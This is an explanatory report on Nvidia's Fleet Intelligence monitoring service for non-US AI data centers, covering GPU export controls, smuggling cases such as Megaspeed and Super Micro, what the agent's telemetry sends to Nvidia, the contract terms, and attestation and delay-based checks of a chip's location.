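# Chip-maker monitoring of AI data centers and the privacy and sovereignty of customers

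## Why chip makers and governments want to see into customers' data centers

An AI data center houses thousands of specialized chips for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The company that owns or runs it (the operator) normally buys those chips outright, and the company that designed them (the chip maker) used to learn little about them after the sale. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the dominant AI chip maker, said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia monitoring service that checks the identity and location of the hardware. Neoclouds are cloud providers whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia says its aim is to combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

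This kind of monitoring is part of compute governance, the attempt to steer how AI develops by controlling or monitoring the chips it runs on. The data comes from inside other companies' premises, often in other countries. Data that helps an export official find a missing chip may also let a supplier see how fast an operator is growing, or let a foreign government see how much computing power a country has.

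### What the chips are and why governments restrict them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can perform the huge numbers of simple, simultaneous calculations that neural networks need. In *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the U.S. Department of Justice says that Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs, which recur in smuggling cases, have both civilian and military uses.

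A government that wants to slow a rival's AI work has few options besides restricting its access to advanced chips. Anyone can copy the file that contains a trained model, and researchers publish many of their methods. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects that can be counted, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to control exports of advanced chips above certain specifications, and it tightened the rules a year later. Under these rules, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, a seller needs a license to ship such chips to China or Hong Kong.

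Control over where chips go is strongest at the first sale and weakens further down the supply chain. Nvidia's chips typically go to a manufacturer that builds them into servers, then perhaps to a distributor, then to a cloud company, which rents them to tenants. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had come "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The law also does little at the end of the chain, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China.

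### The evidence of diversion

Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a place or user that the export rules do not allow. Estimates of how much occurs depend heavily on the counting method.

The most cautious count comes from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are tiny in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out.

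Criminal cases are much larger. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for buyers in China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Super Micro made the servers, and its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw is one of the defendants. He has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) noted that the case did not name Super Micro itself. In another case, Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling after an investigation that covered at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a smaller 2026 case in which the alleged route ran through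 Thailand.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered; Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and almost nine-tenths of that comes from two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China's gray market and their sales, gives a similar total, which is some support for the overall estimate.

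Nvidia regards this smuggling as marginal. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed diversion of less than 0.5% (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That figure measures something different from Epoch AI's, because court cases cover only smuggling that was detected and prosecuted.

### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, shows why counting chips may not be enough to establish whether any were smuggled. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so are unexplained, but they could be in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility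 that none were diverted.

Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that the company had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Even if literally true, this would not account for chips that were never deployed. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the statement a lie and pointed to reports of Megaspeed's chips turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

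Bloomberg found a serial number in a loan filing for a Shanghai data center and matched it to a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 restricted chips. The rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang had once called it too big to smuggle. A public warranty database led to the Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, which would not name its buyer, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, has links to the site. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the chips there, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

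Under questioning, Huang conceded publicly for the first time that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed. He also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centers, and that Nvidia put it on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. The Justice Department is still investigating.

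### Where the chips are, who uses them and what they compute

"Visibility" into a data center can mean three different things, and each demands more intrusive data than the last.

To locate a chip, an observer needs its identity and some measurement of its position, neither of which has to include anything about the people using it. This information would help considerably in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, where the dispute is about whether hardware stayed in the country listed on the invoice.

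A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. Others can log in from abroad. Epoch AI left such use out of its smuggling estimate because US rules, as of April 2026, generally permitted it; BIS issued rules against remote access in November. Nvidia has also reportedly required that customers outside China account for at least 51% of the computing services cloud providers supply, Tom's Hardware noted. Location data can't show whether a provider meets that quota. Checking it requires customer lists, contracts and login records, and often the names of the owners behind a shell company. None of this information is stored on the chip,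 and most of it is in the operator's files.

Even a known tenant in a permitted country could use the same hardware to train a model for a weapons program or to sort medical scans. Telling these uses apart requires knowing at least how many chips run together, how hard and for how long. It may also require seeing the code and training data, which for many tenants are the most valuable things they own. Telemetry, the measurements a machine sends out about itself, such as power draw and temperature, may be used to spot a failing chip but can also provide clues about the job the chip is doing.

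### Who stands to gain and lose

The United States, as the exporting government, wants evidence it can act on and already gets some through the chip maker. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). If the government asks for too much, foreign buyers may distrust American hardware.

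For Nvidia, monitoring is partly a defense. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether the company knew its client in the Megaspeed affair. A chip maker that can show where its products are can better answer such questions and argue for continued exports, but it also has a harder time claiming ignorance. Monitoring also invites suspicion abroad. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

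Operators mostly want chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval, though he called the new US rules "another hurdle" and feared they would vilify an entire region. An operator gives up bargaining power, since its most important supplier learns how many chips it has and perhaps how busy they are. The tenant is probably in the weakest position. It may benefit indirectly if its provider keeps receiving hardware, but a company it has no contract with could learn about its work.

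The host government is the government of the country where the data center is located. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for high-end AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for US-based companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The governments of these countries have a reason to welcome proof that chips stay where they should, but less reason to let a foreign company, subject to foreign law, keep a running inventory of their national computing capacity.

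### Confidentiality, privacy and sovereignty

People often object to monitoring on grounds of "privacy", a word that covers at least three separate interests. Commercial confidentiality protects a firm's business information, such as its spare capacity or its customer list. Personal privacy protects identifiable people. Data sovereignty is the claim that data produced in a country should be subject to that country's law and control, and a state can make that claim even when no company involved objects.

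Suppose a Malaysian operator agrees to send serial numbers and chip temperatures to a server in the United States. The Malaysian government may still object, even though the operator has consented and the data identifies no one. Moving the server to Kuala Lumpur under Malaysian control would answer much of that objection, but it would not help an operator who does not want its supplier to read the data. Keeping a log of engineers' sign-in times in the country and away from competitors would protect sovereignty and trade secrets, but someone could still use the log to reconstruct a person's working day.

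A data center exposure can involve very little personal data. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through an Nvidia tool for monitoring server health. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders can often reach that tool, sometimes without a password. Lava learned what hardware the company was running, but not where the machines were.

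### Paper records and site visits

Before chip makers built monitoring software, enforcement relied on documents and inspections. The buyer declared who would use the goods and where, the exporter kept the records, and officials or company staff might later visit to check that the goods were there.

Documents are reliable only if the people who fill them in are honest. In the Houston investigation, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a less conspicuous method, in which restricted GPUs are hidden in large orders covering many products and vendors.

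Inspectors can be shown fake goods. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection and moved the serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce Department inspection to December 2025.

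Visits sometimes turn up warning signs. When BIS officials went to Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024, they found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware. But inspectors need access, which Megaspeed partly refused, and a visit covers only a single day. Tom's Hardware has also reported that in other schemes, smugglers removed the accelerators from the servers after the inspection. US authorities have also hidden trackers in some server shipments at high risk of diversion, a tactic Reuters uncovered and Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products* summarizes. These trackers are typically in the packaging, so they follow a chip only until someone unpacks it.

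By December 2025, the White House and lawmakers from both parties were calling for stronger measures against chip smuggling, and Nvidia had begun demonstrating software that estimates a chip's location from inside the data center. The company says it will also keep inspecting customer sites.

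## What monitoring software sends out of the data center

Fleet Intelligence relies on a small monitoring program, the agent, which runs on each server. By default, the agent sends data to Nvidia every minute. Nvidia's documentation describes many ways for operators to reduce what the agent sends, but it dates from before the November 2026 requirement, when joining was voluntary. It leaves unclear which of these options a neocloud may use once joining is compulsory.

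### Installing the agent

According to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, an operator first fills in a survey and an application, which Nvidia reviews. Approved operators log in through NGC, Nvidia's online portal. Their staff then install the agent on each GPU server as a Linux package or through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. A preliminary check looks for a supported GPU, a recent enough driver and the other Nvidia tools the agent needs.

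Nvidia also has to identify which customer a machine belongs to. A member of staff creates an enrollment token, a secret string that works like a temporary password, and chooses how long it stays valid. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* warns that the token appears on screen only once. The agent sends the token to Nvidia over an encrypted connection, receives a second credential in exchange, and stores that credential along with the addresses that will receive its data. The server appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.

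An operator can unenroll a server by running a command that deletes the credentials and addresses from it. Nvidia's *Usage* page says exports then stop until someone enrolls the server again. The page does not mention any effect on the data Nvidia already holds.

### How readings get from the chip to Nvidia

Sensors and counters on a GPU send their readings to the driver, the software the operating system uses to control the chip. The driver passes them to the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), Nvidia's standard tool for measuring and checking GPUs in servers, and the agent collects them from DCGM. The agent gets information about the processor, memory, disks, network and operating system from the server itself, according to Nvidia's *Architecture* page.

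Nvidia built the agent on GPUd, an existing open-source program for monitoring GPUs, according to the agent's README file (Nvidia, 2026). The agent adds enrollment, attestation (a cryptographic check of the chip's identity and firmware) and the connection to Nvidia's cloud.

The agent uses the readings to check whether each component is healthy and makes the results available on the server. If the server is enrolled, three routines send data out. One sends measurements, events and health results every minute, and another sends an inventory of the machine every hour. The third runs attestation once a day, though at the service's general release this worked only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

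### What leaves the server

Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists 23 components the agent can monitor, all on by default. Eleven get their readings through DCGM. These include power, temperature, clock speed, memory, utilization, traffic on the links between chips, and profiling, which measures in more detail how a program uses the chip. Most of the others cover faults, networking and the rest of the server.

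| Data | On by default? | Default interval | How the operator can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory, link traffic and profiling | Yes | 1 minute | Exclude single components, or all measurements |
| GPU faults and other events | Yes | 1 minute | Exclude single components, or all events |
| Processor, memory, disk and network measurements | Yes | 1 minute | Exclude single components, or all measurements |
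| Health results | Yes | 1 minute | Turn off health data |
| GPU type, number and serial numbers; driver, firmware and kernel versions; host name and network addresses | Yes | 1 hour | Turn off the inventory routine and machine information |
| Attestation evidence | Yes, on supported chips | 24 hours | Turn off attestation |
| Location | In the inventory report | Not stated | No separate setting |
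| Container information | Unclear | Not stated | No separate setting |

The documentation doesn't show which settings control some of the fields. The table assumes that host names and network addresses are sent with the hourly inventory, which is most likely. It's less clear which setting, if any, controls the location. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page, which defines the report's fields, lists city, country, latitude and longitude but doesn't explain where they come from. If Nvidia works them out from the server's public network address, turning off a setting on the server might not keep them out of the report.

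Containers are sealed packages in which operators often run their tenants' programs, so information about them could be sensitive. The README lists containers among the things the agent monitors, but none of the 23 components is named after them. An operator could find out what container information the agent reports, if any, by having it write its output to a local file and reading the file, a check that Nvidia recommends.

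Some of the data is more than simple numbers. Nvidia gives GPU faults numbered codes called XIDs, and its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a fix that made the fault analyzer read the raw operating system message instead of a processed version. That suggests the message text leaves the server along with the code. The notes also mention a measurement called "Running PIDs". A PID is the number an operating system assigns to a running program, and the notes don't make clear whether Nvidia receives a count of these programs or a list.

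Operators can also change the export interval from one minute to anything between one second and 24 hours, and they can run the inventory and attestation routines as often as every five minutes. But they probably can't cut back on reporting unnoticed. The agent sends a signal that it is running, and a dashboard chart shows the percentage of machines online over the past ten days. Since version 1.6, the agent has also reported to the service how often it takes measurements. Because Nvidia hosts the service, it could in principle see which customers had stopped sending data.

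The release notes also mention a second type of agent, an "out-of-band collector". Such tools usually read from a small management computer on the server's circuit board, so they can keep working when the main operating system is down. The settings in the table apply to the ordinary agent, so an operator who installs both would also need to know what the second one sends.

### The dashboard and the inventory report

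The dashboard shows the operator its whole fleet on one screen, and the operator can open any machine to see its hardware, software versions, faults and graphs of recent activity. Machines in the same place form a "compute zone", so a company can compare its sites in different countries. Other software can retrieve the same information. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* page describes a request that returns one server's resources, system information and health, and Nvidia also supplies a command-line tool for reading data from the service.

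Nvidia offers the service to tenants as well as to the owners of the hardware, so a tenant could learn about a fault before its cloud provider mentions it. The provider can also set up alerts to follow the condition of machines that a tenant is using. Each manages its own alerts, but both can see any rule that silences an alert.

The inventory report is the part of the service closest to what an export official needs. For each server, it lists the host name, public and private network addresses, the number and type of GPUs, their serial numbers and the latest attestation result. It also records when the operator enrolled the machine and when anyone removed it. Removed machines stay in the report, which would help an investigator find out when a server disappeared.

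How far back an investigator could look depends partly on the operator. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, but the operator can choose a different period on Nvidia's *Settings* page. The page doesn't specify whether a shorter period also applies to backups or to data that Nvidia has already combined with other customers' data. The server keeps its own copy of measurements and events for 24 hours unless the operator changes that.

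Customers can download the inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Reports* page recommends signed reports for regulatory compliance, audits and supply-chain checks, and anyone with Nvidia's public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, which is an improvement on a spreadsheet that an operator fills in by hand.

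A signed report doesn't prove that its list of chips is complete. Servers without the monitoring agent never appear in it, and operators can filter a report by date, group or location before downloading it. An official would need to know which filters the operator used and have sales records to compare with the report. For example, a signed list of the chips Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites would not have shown where the uncounted chips were.

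### Keeping the data on site

The agent can run without sending anything to Nvidia. In offline mode, it writes its readings as ordinary data files to a folder the operator chooses, for a length of time the operator sets. Nvidia intends this mode for sites without network access, but an operator could also use it to inspect the data before deciding whether to enroll.

Operators could also send the data somewhere else. According to the README, the agent can export to any destination compatible with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. That could be the operator's own server or one run by the host government, but enrollment requires a server that can exchange tokens with the agent. Someone would have to build that server, because the Fleet Intelligence service itself is "hosted by NVIDIA", according to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page. It would be easier to have the agent publish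 its readings on the local network, where Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, can collect them.

An operator that only wants to keep its GPUs healthy may not need the agent. DCGM already runs on the server and supplies most of the GPU readings, and nothing it measures has to leave the data center. The operator would have to build its own dashboard and would lose Nvidia's suggestions for repairs, but large cloud companies usually have staff who can do this.

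Local data is much less useful to a suspicious outsider, because an operator could edit a file before handing it over and Nvidia signs only reports that its own service generated. Running DCGM alone reveals the least but is the easiest arrangement to cheat. Sending the data to a host government's server is a middle option. Nvidia would no longer receive the data automatically, but the United States would have to trust whoever ran the server.

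### "Customer managed" and "anonymous"

When Nvidia first announced the software, it called the service optional and the telemetry "customer managed and customizable". The settings largely match this description, since an operator can turn off individual measurements, shorten the retention period and revoke tokens, at least while participation is voluntary.

Customers don't control everything that happens to their data after it is sent. In its post on the general release, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence would "continuously gather anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults across all installations. Nvidia plans to use this data to train models that predict when a chip will fail. Customers could benefit, since a fault that one operator sees twice a year may show a clear pattern across hundreds of thousands of chips.

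The two statements are compatible if "customer managed" refers only to what leaves the server, but an operator might reasonably have understood it more broadly. Nvidia's post doesn't explain what makes the signals anonymous. Removing a company's name from a record may not be enough if the record still contains a serial number. The agent also has no setting that allows data to reach the operator's own dashboard but keeps it out of the shared pool. An operator could stop sending faults and health results, but it would then lose the alerts that made the service worth installing.

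### What the terms leave open

The Fleet Intelligence documentation doesn't identify the contract that determines who owns the data and what Nvidia may do with it. The agent's open-source license covers its code but not the data it collects. Nvidia may have separate terms for the service or negotiate them with individual customers. The closest general terms are in Nvidia's cloud agreement (2025), which covers its cloud services and the software customers install to use them, unless more specific terms take precedence.

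If that agreement applies, who owns telemetry and how Nvidia may use it depend largely on whether it counts as "User Content", meaning content that a customer uploads, stores or shares. Customers own their User Content, and Nvidia may generally use it only to provide the service. A different clause allows Nvidia to collect measurements, logs, settings and lists of installed applications to "operate and improve" the service. Telemetry seems to fit that clause better, because a program collects it automatically. If so, Nvidia could probably use it to train failure-prediction models. The clause is less clear about using the data to plan sales or design new chips, and the section on ownership doesn't mention such data.

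The same classification would affect how much an operator could recover if its data leaked. The agreement doesn't cap Nvidia's liability for breaching confidentiality, except where User Content is involved. For User Content, the cap is $100 or what the customer paid for the service over the previous year, whichever is greater. Fleet Intelligence is free, so an operator that got its telemetry treated as User Content might recover no more than $100.

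An operator could also argue that its inventory is confidential information, which Nvidia may use only to carry out the agreement and may not normally show to third parties. That protection lasts five years from disclosure. A valid order from a court or government body can override it, but Nvidia must warn the customer first unless the law prevents it.

Nvidia may not need an order to report a customer to the authorities. The agreement lets it investigate violations and "report activities to law enforcement, regulators or other authorities". Customers also promise to obey US export law, so suspected smuggling would plausibly count as a violation. The right to report is "subject to the terms in the Agreement", so the confidentiality rules might limit it. The agreement doesn't specify whether Nvidia could volunteer a customer's entire inventory or only the records related to a suspected breach.

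Customers have less freedom to share, since they need written permission to give third parties performance data about Nvidia's GPUs. Read literally, this clause could stop an operator from showing its own measurements to an outside auditor, although Nvidia presumably meant it for published speed comparisons.

These terms do little for tenants because the contract is between Nvidia and the operator. It makes the operator responsible for informing its users and obtaining any necessary consent from them. Nvidia's separate data processing addendum (Nvidia, 2025) covers personal data in content that customers upload, and the main agreement applies it only to services whose specific terms call for it. The addendum might therefore not cover a host name that contains an engineer's name.

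### Other chip makers

Fleet Intelligence monitors only servers with Nvidia GPUs, so an operator that also uses AMD or Intel chips needs other tools for those. The important question about any such tool is whether it sends data to the chip maker or keeps it with the operator. Google makes AI chips but runs most of them in its own data centers and rents out access, so it doesn't need an agent on someone else's server to know where those chips are or how busy they are.

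## How a chip proves its identity and location

The monitoring agent runs on a server that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could in principle make it report false serial numbers or a false address. An export official needs evidence that is harder to fake. Attestation provides such evidence of a chip's identity by using a secret key inside the chip. The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time how quickly it answers a message. The organization that checks the answers is called the verifier. Nvidia is the verifier in Fleet Intelligence, but another organization could fill that role.

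### Attestation, step by step

In attestation, a chip proves its identity with a unique cryptographic key embedded in it (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). The key has a private half, which stays in the chip and produces signatures, and a public half, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. Nvidia also puts a digital certificate on each data-center GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The certificate links the public half of the key to that GPU and shows that Nvidia made it.

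When a check runs, the agent queries the GPU for measurements of its current state, especially of its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. A measurement is usually a short number calculated from the firmware, and changing even a small part of the code changes the number. The chip signs the measurements, and the agent sends them over a secure channel to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.

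That service compares them with a list of expected values, which Nvidia calls a Reference Integrity Manifest. Nvidia generates these lists when it builds the vBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The service reports a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, depending on whether the values match, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard. Nvidia says the service can also run checks on demand, in addition to the daily one.

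A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip produced the signature and that its firmware matched a version Nvidia recognizes. Attestation would have caught the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because a dummy has no key to sign with. Someone with a hair dryer can move a serial-number sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen by serial number first, then confirm by attestation of a running chip. A fail is harder to interpret, because it could mean tampering or just outdated firmware.

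Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though it can monitor the H100 and H200, which belong to the Hopper generation, in other ways. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the hardware, since researchers have already built a location check that uses the H100's ability to prove its identity. In December 2025, Nvidia was exploring ways to bring its own location feature to Hopper and the older Ampere generation, TRT World reported.

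Attestation doesn't show who is using the chip, what it is computing or where it is, so a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai would still pass.

### Turning a delay into a distance

More familiar ways to locate a device suit this purpose badly. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares several. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 meters, but cheap equipment can fake the signals, and real ones may not reach inside a data center. Methods based on cell towers and Wi-Fi are accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in cities, but they usually require an antenna on the chip and depend on infrastructure that is easy to manipulate.

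An internet address is even weaker evidence of location, because a proxy or VPN can route traffic through one country while the hardware sits in another. Lava, which traced the exposed B300 chips to China by their internet addresses, warned that such a location "is not definitive", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

A delay check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the round trip took. The number has to be new each time so that no one can record an answer and replay it after moving the chip.

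Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. In a round trip of t milliseconds, a signal can therefore travel at most 200t kilometers in total, and half of that is the outward journey. The greatest possible distance d between chip and landmark, in kilometers, is:

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t

Suppose an operator says that its chips are in Singapore, and one of them responds to a Singapore landmark in 1 millisecond. The chip must be within 100 kilometers of the landmark, which rules out everywhere in China. Shenzhen, for example, is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a round trip would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight fiber. But Johor Bahru, across the strait in Malaysia, is about 20 kilometers from central Singapore, so the chip could be in either country. Ruling out Johor Bahru would require a response within about 0.2 milliseconds, and network equipment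 and the chip's own processing could easily take that long.

A cautious verifier might assume 300 kilometers per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, in case part of the route goes by radio. The chip in the example could then be up to 150 kilometers away, which makes no difference to the conclusion about Shenzhen.

Ordinary network problems such as detours, congestion and slow processing delay the chip's answer, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. An operator can also add delay on purpose, but that can only make a chip in Singapore look as if it might be in Shenzhen, not the reverse. An honest operator has every reason to avoid that. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, co-author of the 2026 study, says that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

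A delay check can locate a chip only if the reply comes from that chip. Without a signature, a quick reply would show only that some machine was near the landmark, and the chip itself might be in another country. The check therefore needs attestation or some other proof of the chip's identity.

### Combining several landmarks

One landmark narrows a chip's location to a circle on the map, and a second can shrink that area considerably. Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are about 310 kilometers apart. A chip that answers landmarks in both cities in 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of each. That places it in a lens-shaped area between the cities, roughly 90 kilometers wide and 250 long, which includes neither city.

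Circles like these are reliable but often large, because real cables don't run straight. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post about this method, reports response times measured from British Columbia to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in September 2024. Amazon's were several times faster, while Microsoft's implied a distance that stretched across the Pacific. The post appears to multiply the full round-trip time by 200 kilometers per millisecond, which would double every distance. That wouldn't explain the gap between the two companies, which may come partly from where their servers are.

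A verifier can narrow the area by estimating where the chip probably is, as well as ruling out where it can't be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one method, in which the verifier collects past delays for each landmark, uses them to work out which locations are likely for a given response time, and picks the location that best fits all the landmarks together.

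The estimate is more precise than the circles but loses their main advantage, because it assumes normal traffic and can be shifted by unusual delays, whether accidental or deliberate. The circles are enough for an official who wants to know only whether a chip could be in China, but finding a chip that has disappeared requires the estimate. The IAPS study treats these as separate problems and concludes that the anti-smuggling version is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general version still needs work.

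### How accurate the method is

Published accuracy figures vary widely, partly because they describe different things. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the calculation used and other conditions. Two groups that support the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks, give single figures. The CAIS Action Fund puts accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometers) and describes this as precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy".

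That conclusion is too strong, because a median error of 60 miles means half of all estimates are off by more than that. Such errors hardly matter for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but they could matter a great deal for one in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border.

The most optimistic figure is about 20 miles (32 kilometers), which press reports attribute to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took it from Tech Times, which cited CSET. CSET's online summary of the research doesn't mention a distance. According to the summary, timing checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and the best system would probably combine them with a few inspections.

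Locating a chip to within 20 miles (32 kilometers) is plausible in the best case, when a landmark is nearby. A chip that far from the landmark could answer in about a third of a millisecond if nothing slowed the signal down. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the precision could be very high if the landmark were very close to the device. A landmark inside the same data center could, in principle, confirm which building the chip is in.

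Accuracy therefore depends partly on money. Good coverage of the whole world would take fewer than 500 landmarks, according to research described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. IAPS estimated that a simpler, software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even the highest of these sums is small for a company that sells single racks for millions of dollars.

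Little field evidence supports the estimates. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, but Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype "rudimentary" and don't report how far off its results were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) said the method had relatively low precision and estimated that it would take two to four years. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald included it among measures that governments and companies could introduce in about one year.

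The evidence supports using delay checks to tell Malaysia from most of China, the kind of question at stake in the Megaspeed case, but not to tell one data center from its neighbor.

### What Nvidia has disclosed about its own version

Software that Nvidia was demonstrating in late 2025 could indicate which country a chip was operating in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). An Nvidia official said it would use communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that its accuracy would be comparable to other internet-based services. This standard is vague because such services often get the country right and the city wrong.

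Nvidia's announcement of the finished service explains attestation in some detail but doesn't mention delays or landmarks, so it's unclear where the coordinates in the inventory report come from. A timed and signed answer is real evidence against a smuggler, but an address lookup would be little better than the evidence Lava warned about.

Coverage is also limited so far. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Before the November requirement, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software, as Tom's Hardware noted.

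### Where the assurance runs out

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a delay check would therefore miss any diversion between export and installation, because chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond. It would not have detected the sealed crates that US officials found at Megaspeed's Malaysian site. A missing response is also ambiguous, since the chip may have broken, its owner may have switched it off or someone may have taken it to China.

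The verifier needs a registry that lists who bought each chip and where it should be, so that a chip that never reports, or stops reporting, gives investigators a reason to visit. IAPS argues that a registry would also make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state evaders. An evader might fake the locations of a few chips, but cheating on a large scale would require keeping up the deception for thousands at once.

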